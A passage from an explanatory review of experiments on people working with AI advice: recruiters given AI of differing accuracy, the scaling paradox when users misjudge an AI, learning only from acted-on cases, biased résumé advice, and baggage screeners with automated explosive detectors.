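The people in these models know exactly how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens when they don't. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among projects. Each project takes a setup time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). Here s is the AI's scale and α is how well scale translates into success at this task. The worker then spends time t reviewing the result, and corrects a failed attempt with probability 1 − e^(−t). The worker chooses t to maximise the number of successes per unit of time:

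(1 − e^(−αs−t)) ÷ (t + t₀)

Workers know the AI's scale but may misjudge α. If they judge it correctly, a better AI never lowers output, because they spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If they overestimate it enough, they cut their reviewing so much that a better AI can reduce output, even below what they would achieve alone. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. If workers underestimate the AI, output grows more slowly as the AI improves, but it never falls.

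The table shows the number of successful projects per 100 units of the worker's time, calculated using their formula with a setup time of 1.

| AI's success rate alone | Correct view of α | Worker thinks α is twice as high | Worker thinks α is half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 15% | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.3 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |

The overestimating worker believes the AI with a 30% success rate succeeds 51% of the time, and so stops reviewing its work. Output drops to 30.0, from 33.7 with the weaker AI. At a true success rate of 50%, not reviewing is the right choice anyway, so the mistaken belief does no harm.

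This conflicts less than it may seem to with Dell'Acqua, whose screener knows the AI's precision and can still do worse with a better one, because accuracy can fall while output grows. Even when workers in this example judge the AI correctly, the share of their projects that succeed falls from 68% without AI to 66%, 62% and then 50% as the AI improves. The share rises again only after they stop reviewing altogether, so it is also U-shaped. Output grows because the workers use the time they save to take on more projects. An employer with a fixed number of applications would get no extra output to offset the lower accuracy.

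So a better AI can reduce team accuracy even when people don't overestimate it, but overestimation makes the loss larger. Overestimation can also reduce accuracy where correct beliefs would not. If the fallible recruiter above believed that the 75% AI was 85% accurate, team accuracy would fall from 79.0% to 77.7%.

Qi and Wang give several reasons why experience may not correct such mistakes. An AI's performance varies between tasks, so success at one is a poor guide to another, and new models often arrive before people have learned how good the old ones were. People may also rely too much on how hard a task is for humans when they judge an AI, an idea examined in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). A chatbot that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry" looks incompetent by that standard, yet it may outperform people at tasks they find difficult.

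Low effort makes learning harder still. A screener who checks only the doubtful cases never discovers the AI's confident mistakes.

### Learning only from the cases one acts on

In many screening jobs, even a diligent person learns the truth about only some cases. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform biopsies. She finds out whether a patient had the disease only if she performs the biopsy. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for each patient and doesn't experiment to test the machine.

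The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. After each biopsy, she updates the odds that it is better:

new odds = old odds × P(its recommendation | truth, better machine) ÷ P(its recommendation | truth, worse machine)

After a case with no biopsy, she leaves the odds unchanged. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. Her belief also affects what she learns next, because it determines when she overrides the machine and therefore which patients have biopsies.

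They first analyse two simpler situations. In one, the doctor always follows her own judgement and only records whether the machine's recommendations were right. She eventually learns how accurate the machine is, because she biopsies some patients it flagged and some it cleared.

In the other, she always follows the machine, so she biopsies only the patients it flags and in effect mistakes its positive predictive value for its accuracy. If the disease is rare enough, so many flags are false alarms that she decides even the better machine is worse than she is. If the disease is common enough, most flags are correct even from the worse machine, and she decides that machine is better than she is.

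In the full model, the doctor moves between these two situations as her belief changes, which can lead to two kinds of failure. She may alternate forever between trusting a better machine and overriding it, or she may become convinced that a worse machine is better.

### A hiring example

A manager who learns how good applicants are only by hiring them faces the same problem. Suppose she judges 80% of applicants correctly. Her AI judges either 85% or 75% correctly, but she doesn't know which. It is equally accurate for good and bad applicants, and its errors are unrelated to hers.

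Suppose first that 30% of applicants are suitable, and that she will hire anyone with at least a 30% chance of being suitable because she thinks missing a suitable applicant is worse than hiring an unsuitable one. She then does best to follow the AI if she thinks it is more likely to be the 85% version, and otherwise to follow her own judgement.

Each hire the AI was right about multiplies the odds that it is the 85% version by 0.85/0.75, or 1.13, and each hire it was wrong about multiplies them by 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. One mistake therefore cancels about four correct recommendations, and the manager's confidence tends to rise only if the AI is right about more than 80.3% of the people she hires.

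If the AI really is the 85% version, it proves right about 85% of the people she hires while she relies on her own judgement, so her confidence in it grows. Eventually she starts to follow it and hires only people it recommends. Just 70.8% of them are suitable, because suitable applicants are scarce, and her confidence falls until she goes back to her own judgement. Her confidence in the AI then starts to grow again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

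Now suppose that 70% of applicants are suitable and that she hires only those with at least a 70% chance of being suitable. If the AI is the 75% version, 87.5% of the people it recommends are suitable, so following it makes her more confident in it. If she starts out 60% sure that it is the better version and makes seven good hires and one bad one on its advice, she will be 68% sure. She may follow it forever, although an unlucky run of bad hires could make her use her own judgement again, and she would then see the AI's weakness.

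| Suitable applicants | True AI accuracy | AI right about hires while she follows it | AI right about hires while she follows herself | Eventual belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 70.8% | 85% | Never settles |
| 30% | 75% | 56.3% | 75% | Correct |
| 70% | 85% | 93.0% | 85% | Correct |
| 70% | 75% | 87.5% | 75% | Correct or wrong, depending on luck |

With these two possible AIs, she can hesitate forever only if fewer than 41.9% of applicants are suitable, and her misplaced trust can last only if more than 57.6% are. Between those limits, she learns correctly whichever AI she has.

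The loss of accuracy is moderate in this example. Hesitating leaves her accuracy between her own 80% and the AI's 85%, and misplaced trust reduces it from 80% to 75%. But the example shows why someone with no aversion to algorithms might still keep overriding a better AI. Whenever the evidence favours the AI, she tries relying on it again, and the evidence then turns against it.

### What would make learning possible

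The manager mistakenly ignores the applicants she turned away. She doesn't know how they would have performed, but the AI's recommendations about them still contain information about its accuracy. When 30% of applicants are suitable, the 85% accurate AI rejects 64% of all applicants and the 75% accurate AI rejects 60%. The manager's own judgement would agree with about 76% of the better AI's rejections and 72.5% of the worse one's. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that someone who took full account of such differences would always learn which AI they had.

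The manager may not need to give this information its full weight. In the example with the 85% AI, the formula implies that she would stop hesitating if she gave these unverified cases slightly more than half their proper weight. Even that would be hard, because she would have to notice differences of a few percentage points and know the base rate, her own accuracy and what each version of the AI would be expected to do.

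Learning the truth about every case would also solve the problem, with much less calculation. An employer could come close to this by following the careers of rejected applicants or hiring a few of them at random. Random hiring is costly, and the equivalent for a doctor would be performing biopsies that seemed unnecessary. Experiments can separately test whether people learn well when they do get complete feedback.

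Giving extra weight to the AI's mistakes is not a general remedy, because it makes people less likely to overrate a poor AI but more likely to underrate a good one. If the manager in the 70% example counted every mistake twice, she would always recognise the 75% AI as the worse one. But she could also permanently reject the 85% AI, which she would otherwise have learned to trust.

All these results assume that the AI's quality stays fixed and that a manager learns soon after hiring someone whether the decision was right. In practice she may not find out for months, and the software may have changed by then. The results also describe what managers believe after an unlimited number of cases. A manager who makes ten hires a year could hold a wrong belief for a long time, even if she would eventually correct it.

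An AI can also restrict what people learn by choosing which evidence they see. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that selects tests for a doctor, who interprets the results and learns only about the tests she uses. In one example, the doctor greatly overestimates the importance of the most informative of three tests. To get the best prediction for the next patient, the algorithm should leave that test out, which gives an average squared error of 0.0925 instead of 0.2525.

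But if it always leaves the test out, the doctor never learns to interpret the test, and the error stays at 0.09. If she learns a test's true importance after using it once, showing her all three tests would reduce the error to zero from the second patient on, which would make up for the early mistake by the third patient.

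## Recruiters given AI advice of known quality

The manager in the hiring example has to work out for herself how accurate her AI is, and she may never succeed. Dell'Acqua instead told professional recruiters how accurate their AI was before they started. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did no better than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, which suggests that knowing how good the advice is isn't enough to use it well.

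### The task

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online platform for freelancers. All had at least a year's experience, and they charged an average of about $40 an hour. Each recruiter saw 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to interview each applicant. They could choose as many applicants as they liked but were instructed to consider only mathematical ability. They clicked buttons to reveal parts of an application, such as the applicant's education, and Dell'Acqua recorded their clicks and the time they spent.

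Dell'Acqua could score rejections as well as interviews because he built the applications from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which tests people's numeracy. Recruiters were right to interview applicants who had scored above a set threshold and to reject those who had scored below it. This makes accuracy easy to measure, though recruiters seldom choose people for a single tested skill.

The recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI. After each of these twelve, they learned whether their decision was right. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the results and a bonus of up to $20, and the recruiters received no feedback on them.

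One group of recruiters had no AI. The 85% accurate AI was the best of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier experiment with the same data. The 75% accurate AI combined two middling entries. A third "AI" reported the right answer, and the instructions described it as correct in more than 99% of cases. After Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 162 remained, about 40 in each group, and they made 5,184 decisions in total.

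### What the recruiters decided

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The figures for accuracy, score and time are the average for unaided recruiters plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of each AI's effect. Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a difference that would often arise by chance (p about 0.5). Calculating back from the p-value gives the range of differences compatible with the data, from a two-point disadvantage for the 75% AI to a four-point advantage. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right about two points more often than those with no AI, which could also be due to chance.

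The result the experiment is known for comes from the confidence-weighted score. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. A right decision scores from 6 at the lowest confidence to 10 at the highest, and a wrong one from 5 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. Recruiters using the 75% AI scored 0.21 points higher, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05 depending on which recruiter characteristics Dell'Acqua controlled for.

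About two-thirds of that lead must come from how well the recruiters' confidence matched their accuracy, rather than from who got an interview. The average score of unaided recruiters implies that they typically gave their confidence as about 4 out of 5. At that level, turning a wrong decision into a right one adds about seven points, so a lead of one percentage point in accuracy would raise the average score by only about 0.07, a third of the lead. The better match between confidence and accuracy could matter to an employer who ranks applicants by the recruiter's confidence, but not to one who interviews everybody the recruiter selects.

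Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance as his main outcomes. One borderline result out of two is weak evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions. The results are much stronger evidence against the common assumption that making the AI ten points more accurate makes the team ten points more accurate, since even the favourable end of the range puts users of the 85% AI only about two points ahead.

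The difference in time is far clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than unaided recruiters, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They opened about the same number of sections, so they seem to have spent longer on the same information. Recruiters still read quickly. Unaided recruiters took about 11 minutes to read the 32 scored applications, at 20 seconds each, although Dell'Acqua was paying them for an hour.

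### How many overrides were mistaken

An override of a yes-or-no recommendation is right only when the AI is wrong, so a team can beat its AI only if more than half of its overrides are justified. The averages in the table are enough to work out how many were:

share of overrides that were mistaken = ½ + (AI accuracy − team accuracy) ÷ (2 × override rate)

Dell'Acqua does not report this share. The following numbers are a calculation from his averages, for every 100 applications.

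| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 47 | 26 |
| Mistaken overrides (the AI was right) | 23 | 18 |
| Justified overrides (the AI was wrong) | 24 | 8 |
| AI mistakes that the recruiter accepted | 1 | 7 |

Recruiters were wrong about 70% of the time when they overrode the 85% AI, and about half the time when they overrode the 75% AI. Users of the 85% AI would have been right about ten percentage points more often if they had always followed it. Users of the 75% AI could have followed it every time, without reading any applications, and done about as well as they did.

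But the 53% follow rate looks too low. A recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time and ignores the 75% AI would still agree with it on about 61% of applications if their errors were unrelated, and on more if the same applications misled them both. The reported rate also implies that recruiters caught 24 of the AI's 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who misjudge more than a quarter of applicants on their own. Dell'Acqua doesn't comment on this, and the problem may lie in how he coded or estimated the variable.

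Uncertainty about the follow rate affects the two shares of mistaken overrides only modestly. Because the 75% AI and its users were almost equally accurate, the formula gives a share of about half at any follow rate. For the 85% AI, changing the follow rate by five percentage points in either direction gives a share between 67% and 75%. The split between caught and accepted mistakes depends much more on the follow rate, and the split for the 75% AI deserves little weight.

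### Inattention or too little deference

Dell'Acqua calls his finding "falling asleep at the wheel". He thinks the 85% AI seemed good enough that recruiters stopped reading carefully and missed mistakes they could have corrected, while recruiters using the 75% AI stayed alert. His formal model has the same trade-off between AI quality and human attention.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critical rereading of the paper, Collins (2024) is unconvinced by the economist's proposal to use a less accurate AI. He points out that recruiters using the 75% accurate AI did barely better than the AI alone, and those using the 85% accurate AI did worse than it would have alone. He argues that, if anything, the recruiters should have relied on the AI more, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

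The accuracy figures support Collins. A recruiter who always followed the 85% AI would be right 85% of the time, so blind following alone cannot bring accuracy down to 74%. Of every 100 applications, its users got 18 wrong by overriding correct advice and seven wrong by accepting incorrect advice, so catching every AI mistake would have prevented only those seven errors.

The recruiters with the perfect AI are even harder to describe as inattentive. They had read in their instructions that it was almost never wrong, and had seen it get eight out of eight applications right. Yet they still read for about 19 seconds and overrode it on 15% of applications, always mistakenly. Assuming they would have judged 72.3% of applicants correctly on their own, they followed the AI in fewer than half of the cases they would otherwise have got wrong.

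Users of the 85% AI also did not read noticeably less than recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI stood out by spending 50% longer on each application. That does not fit the simplest version of Dell'Acqua's model, in which people with no AI check the most when good and bad applicants are equally common. A weaker AI may prompt people to take a second look when they disagree with it, which would be useful, but this is a different effect from a stronger AI making them less attentive.

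Users of the 75% AI, who read for longer, were right in about half of their overrides, compared with only about 30% for users of the 85% AI. The difference in the AIs' accuracy is enough to explain this gap without any difference in attention, because a weaker AI leaves more mistakes to find. The unaided recruiter in the earlier calculation, whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would be right in 47% of disagreements with the 75% AI and 32% of those with the 85% AI, which is close to the observed shares.

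Dell'Acqua interprets another test as showing that following the 85% AI's advice more often made recruiters less accurate. The test uses random assignment to one AI or the other as a source of variation in how often recruiters followed advice. For right-or-wrong decisions, the estimate is well within the range of chance. The method also requires assignment to affect accuracy only by changing how often recruiters followed the AI. But assignment also changed how often the recommendations were right, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of following them.

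Some of the 18 mistaken overrides may still have come from inattention, since a recruiter who only glances at an application can form a wrong impression of it. More time might have helped those recruiters, but accepting the recommendation would also have helped. The experiment cannot separate careless overrides from careful ones that were also wrong.

People can also override AI advice that is usually right. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people reject AI advice because they care how others see them. Participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate, and the task offered little reward for trying harder. The image-concern treatment lowered the share of recommendations that people followed by 4.5 percentage points, and the answers they gave instead were right about a quarter of the time. Recruiters who overrode an equally accurate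 AI were right at a similar rate, 30%.

### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua attributes the 75% AI's advantage largely to experienced recruiters, who he believes were more willing to think for themselves. The table shows how many percentage points each AI added to accuracy for recruiters who did and did not report considerable experience in the field.

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
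| More experienced | +3.1 | +1.0 | +10.9 |
| Less experienced | +0.4 | +2.5 | +16.8 |

With the perfect AI (last column), departing from the advice could only do harm. The less experienced recruiters did worse than the others when working alone (69.9% against 73.2%) but better with the perfect AI (86.7% against 84.1%). Similarly, people who had used AI advice in recruiting before gained 7.9 points from the perfect AI, while the rest gained 14.3.

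Only 49 of the 162 recruiters are in the less experienced group, about a dozen per condition, and even the gaps in the last column could be due to chance. It is plausible that expertise makes people resist advice, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

### What the recruiters knew about their AI

The instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. As Collins notes, the instructions said that the 85% AI had performed "very well", that its developers were "very pleased" with it, and that it had made "a few" mistakes and was right in the "vast majority" of cases. For the 75% AI, the corresponding words were "well", "pleased", "some" and "large majority".

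Any of these words could have affected how long recruiters read or how often they followed the advice. Collins suspects that the percentages themselves had no effect, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range. If he is right, an employer could keep the 85% AI and describe it more modestly. Dell'Acqua did not test this by giving some recruiters the better AI with the weaker AI's description, so his comparison measures the combined effect of better advice and a more flattering description.

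Both descriptions also told recruiters that the AI's mistakes concerned candidates who were "close calls", which may have encouraged overrides. A recruiter could easily take this as a reason to overrule the AI whenever an application looked borderline, but those applications need not be the ones that the AI gets wrong. The description of the perfect AI did not include this remark, so the remark cannot explain the overrides in that group.

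The eight practice applications were too few to correct a misleading impression of the AI's accuracy, so recruiters had to rely mainly on the instructions. An AI that is right 85% of the time makes 1.2 mistakes in eight applications on average, and one that is right 75% of the time makes two. If the practice applications were a random draw, the better AI would make two or more mistakes about a third of the time, and the worse AI would make one or none about as often.

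### Whether they learned to use it

Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for business readers from the HBS AI Institute, where he works, repeats the claim and adds that these recruiters learned the AI's weaknesses. Collins quotes a stronger version from Ethan Mollick, who writes in *Co-Intelligence* that the recruiters with better AI did not improve over time.

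Accuracy in the two halves of the main task shows nothing of the kind:

| | First 16 scored applications | Last 16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.9% | 73.8% | +2.9 |
| 75% AI | 74.2% | 76.9% | +2.7 |
| 85% AI | 72.8% | 76.3% | +3.5 |
| Perfect AI | 84.4% | 85.8% | +1.4 |

Every group improved in the second half, including the one with no AI to learn about, and users of the 85% AI improved slightly more than users of the 75% AI. Practice at the task or easier applications could explain this. Dell'Acqua describes the differences between the halves as minimal.

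There is stronger evidence that the 75% AI's users became more efficient. They spent about 12 seconds longer than unaided recruiters in the first half but only eight seconds longer in the second, and kept the same lead in accuracy. They may have learned where to look, or the extra time they cut may never have helped. Recruiters may also have learned from the eight practice applications with feedback, but Dell'Acqua's analyses of accuracy leave those out.

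The passage from Mollick's book also describes recruiters with better AI as making worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with better AI did about two points better than those with none, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Whether the result would repeat

Dell'Acqua's paper dates from 2022. He completed his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, the same year, and it includes a chapter on keeping people engaged when they work with AI. The HBS AI Institute still cites the 2022 working paper, and there seems to be no later version or direct replication.

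Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the instructions differed only slightly and the result narrowly reached significance. He is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. That seems fair, at least for time, since the ten-second difference is large relative to its uncertainty and appears in both halves, whereas the accuracy result is borderline or absent, depending on the measure.

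A later fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues also gives reason to doubt Dell'Acqua's conclusion. They contrast it with their own finding that better AI information helped even though participants put in less effort. But their participants could tell in each case whether the AI was confident or unsure, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters were told only the percentage of the time the AI was right on average.

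### A stronger assistant for labelling messages

An earlier experiment at IBM also found no benefit from a better AI. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 online workers to sort customers' messages to a phone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". After 21 practice messages with feedback, each worker labelled 79 more without feedback. Some workers had no help. Others saw the five categories an AI rated most likely, with a bar showing its confidence in each, and could open the full list if none seemed right.

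| | No AI | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first suggestion is right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right category among the AI's five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Worker's label matches the first suggestion | – | 45% | 64% |
| Worker accepts a wrong first suggestion | – | 11% | 26% |
| Worker's label is right | 72% | 79% | 78% |

Both AIs were less accurate than an unaided worker, so following the first suggestion every time would have been a bad strategy. They could still help by narrowing 21 categories to five, because a person can reject the first suggestion and still find the right answer on the short list. A recruiter deciding whether to interview someone has no such list, which makes complementarity harder to achieve.

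Desmond and colleagues suggest that the stronger AI's benefit was limited because workers trusted it more, including when it was wrong. The weak AI was often very confident in bad suggestions, which may have made people more cautious. Based on the averages, workers appear to have found the right category for about 72% of messages when the weak AI's first suggestion was wrong, but for only about 60% when the strong AI's was wrong.

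Another possible explanation is that a better AI's mistakes are harder to spot, whether or not workers trust it more. An AI that improves will probably correct its easy mistakes first, leaving the messages that are ambiguous to people too. Workers would then accept more of its remaining mistakes even if they read every message with the same care. The same could be true of the applications that the 85% AI got wrong in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Testing either possibility would require comparing how unaided people do on the cases that each AI gets wrong.

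Response times give little evidence that the stronger AI made workers careless. Workers took about 9.1 seconds per message with it, 8.8 with the weak AI and 9.4 with no AI. With fewer than 20 workers in each group, the experiment could not have detected a small difference in accuracy between the two groups that used AI.

### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment often resisted good advice, but people screening résumés in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) showed little resistance to advice that favoured candidates by race. The experiment included 528 people in the United States, recruited online, most of whom had little hiring experience. They screened candidates for 16 occupations, half with high pay and status and half with low pay and status.

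In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Candidates' names and their memberships in student and cultural associations indicated their race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used the ones that a separate group of people had rated most alike in quality.

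Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI. Its moderate bias either matched the bias they had measured when three real language models ranked résumés or ran in the opposite direction. With severe bias, the AI recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to choose three people, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice included two people from one group and one from the other. The results for high-status jobs follow.

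| AI advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

With severe bias, about 90% of choices matched the AI's preference, whichever group it favoured. For low-status jobs, the figure was about 85%. The close match under moderate bias is weaker evidence of agreement with the AI because it compares overall proportions. Two sets of choices can each favour white candidates 75% of the time and still differ in many individual rounds.

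These follow rates are higher than the 74% for recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI, which is unsurprising given how the tasks differed. Wilson and colleagues made the four candidates equally good, so participants had little evidence of their own to weigh against a recommendation. When a person's own evidence is evenly balanced, giving the advice even a little weight determines the choice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were judging applicants who differed in quality, and often had an opinion before they considered the AI's recommendation.

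Following the AI therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the experiment cannot show whether people would also have accepted a less qualified candidate on its recommendation. It does show that a human reviewer may provide little protection against discrimination between similar candidates. The bias becomes visible only across many choices, since each can look reasonable on its own.

People who thought poorly of the AI's advice could still be influenced by it. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates, participants who later called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs than when there was no AI. Among participants who said the recommendations had been unimportant to them, choices shifted by about four percentage points when severe bias matched common stereotypes and by about 49 when it contradicted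 them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice bias more easily when it matches stereotypes. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions only after making their choices.

The researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test before seeing any résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% in this group. That evidence is not settled, because although the order of the tasks affected how choices differed between high- and low-status jobs, none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant.

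## Baggage screeners and automated aids of varying reliability

Dell'Acqua could score only 32 decisions per recruiter, and needed a numeracy test to establish which were right. Baggage screening suits experiments better. Researchers insert a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, so they know the right answer for every image, and one person can judge several hundred images in about an hour. They also choose which images the aid will flag, often placing the alarms by hand, so they control exactly how reliable it is. Psychologists have run such experiments on students and working screeners for about two decades.

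Many of the simulated aids imitate the explosives detectors at airport checkpoints, which draw a red frame around anything in the image that might be explosive. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre for airport security, airports in most countries automatically send every flagged bag to a further search. In some countries, a screener looks at the framed object first and can dismiss the alarm. The experiments with screeners mostly test how well this review works.

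### When screeners ignore true alarms

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners with three simulated detectors. The first resembled the detectors then in use. The second was stricter and raised fewer alarms, both true and false, but was equally good at telling explosives from harmless objects. The third imitated a detector that the airport switches on for only a quarter of bags.

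| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Share of alarms that were right | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Stricter | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Part-time | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.3 | 32% |

The d′ values can be calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates. The shares of correct alarms (the positive predictive values) imply that about 9% of images contained explosives. At that rate, the part-time detector would find a quarter as many explosives as the current one but be right on more images, about 88% compared with 81%. Hügli and colleagues therefore recommend judging an aid by its d′ and predictive value instead of its accuracy.

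How much the detectors helped depended on the target. Complete bombs have wires, a detonator and a power source, which screeners learn to recognise in training. Screeners found 79–88% of them whichever detector they had, far more than the part-time detector flagged, so there was little room for improvement. Bare explosives lack these parts and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. Screeners were less confident about them and found them less often without help. The two detectors with the higher d′ helped a great deal with these targets.

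But screeners with the current detector also ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after many false ones.

In each group, the share of alarms that screeners acted on was close to the share that were correct. A perfect screener, who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one, would produce the same match, so it is not in itself a sign of distrust. The actual screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so part of the rise from 28% to 48% would have occurred without any change in trust, because more of the stricter detector's alarms were true. The number of explosives that screeners dismissed after the detector had drawn a frame around them is stronger evidence of a problem.

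Dismissing alarms also prevented unnecessary searches. Screeners cleared most of the current detector's false alarms, so they sent about the same share of harmless bags to be searched with each of the three detectors. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags but feasible to search 5% without extra staff. It recommends that airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag to be searched when fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct.

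### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Researchers in this field distinguish two follow rates. Compliance is how often screeners call for a search when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance on silence is how often they pass the bag when it raises none. In this literature, "reliance" alone often means only the second.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance with alarms, because people become less likely to believe the next one. Misses should mainly reduce reliance on the aid's silence, because people who know the aid misses bombs have reason to inspect unflagged bags more closely. If misses are very rare, people may stop inspecting those bags properly and overlook the few bombs among them.

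*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an experiment in which an aid's alarms could look far less reliable to a screener than its all-clears. The 98 screeners analysed each judged 384 images, 16 of which showed a bomb built into a laptop or another electronic device. The aid flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 other images, so only 26% of its alarms were correct. Of the 338 images it did not flag, 334 (99%) contained no bomb.

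Screeners had good reason to trust the aid less when it raised an alarm than when it didn't. Still, a 26% chance that an alarm meant a bomb would justify a search under almost any weighing of needless searches against missed bombs. Screeners acted on far fewer of the true alarms than this risk warranted, especially when passengers had left electronic devices in their bags.

| | Devices in separate trays | Devices inside bags |
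|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners acted on | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that screeners acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs that screeners missed when the aid was silent | 60% | 82% |

These figures imply that screeners found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. The aid alone flagged 75% in both conditions.

The aid raised the same number of false alarms in both conditions, so false alarms alone cannot explain why screeners ignored more true alarms when the devices were inside bags. Screeners also found it harder to tell whether an alarm was correct in that condition. A screener who can't see a bomb inside the red frame may take that as evidence that there isn't one, when the image is too cluttered to tell.

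Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses in the bottom row to screeners relying too much on the aid when it flagged nothing. The evidence for this is weaker. A group with no aid found fewer bombs in trays than the aided group, so it must have missed more than 46% of them. No group screened devices inside bags without the aid's help. Screeners might have missed most of the unflagged bombs anyway, because the bombs were hard to see.

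Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every flagged bag, and the case for doing so holds whichever explanation is right. If screeners could no longer dismiss alarms but judged unflagged bags as before, they would find about 80% of the bombs inside bags, up from 39%. The share of harmless images leading to a search would also rise, from about 3.5% to 13%.

The screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire were not significantly related to their compliance or their reliance on silence. Asking staff whether they trust a detector may therefore reveal little about how they use it.

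### Comparing people with rules for combining judgements

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared the performance of people using an aid to that of seven rules for combining two judgements, to measure how far people with an aid fall short of what they could achieve. Participants recruited at an Australian university judged whether images of coloured dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, both alone and with a 93%-reliable aid. They learned the right answer after every image.

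Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but the aid alone did better than the team. The table shows how much higher or lower their d′ would have been under each rule, across three experiments.

| Rule | How it works | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | Add up both sides' graded evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive side | +0.97 to +1.06 |
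| Equal weighting | Average both sides' graded evidence | +0.88 to +0.97 |
| Shifted threshold | After the aid's answer, require the ideal amount of evidence from oneself before agreeing or disagreeing | +0.65 to +0.75 |
| One "yes" is enough | Answer "no" only if both sides do | +0.40 to +0.52 |
| Better source decides | Always give the answer of whichever side is more sensitive | +0.24 to +0.37 |
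| Probability matching | When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.08 to +0.16 |
| Coin flip | When the two disagree, choose at random | −0.31 to −0.23 |

The ideal-weighting rule, the formula described earlier for combining sensitivities, would give the right answer about 96% of the time with a person who is right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time. Participants achieved about half of this possible 12-point improvement. They would have done better by always following the aid, the more accurate source, which would have required no judgement about individual images.

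Probability matching came closest to participants' d′, but they were not using it. Someone who follows the aid in 93% of disagreements becomes much more willing to answer "orange" whenever the aid does. Participants' answers shifted in that direction, but by much less.

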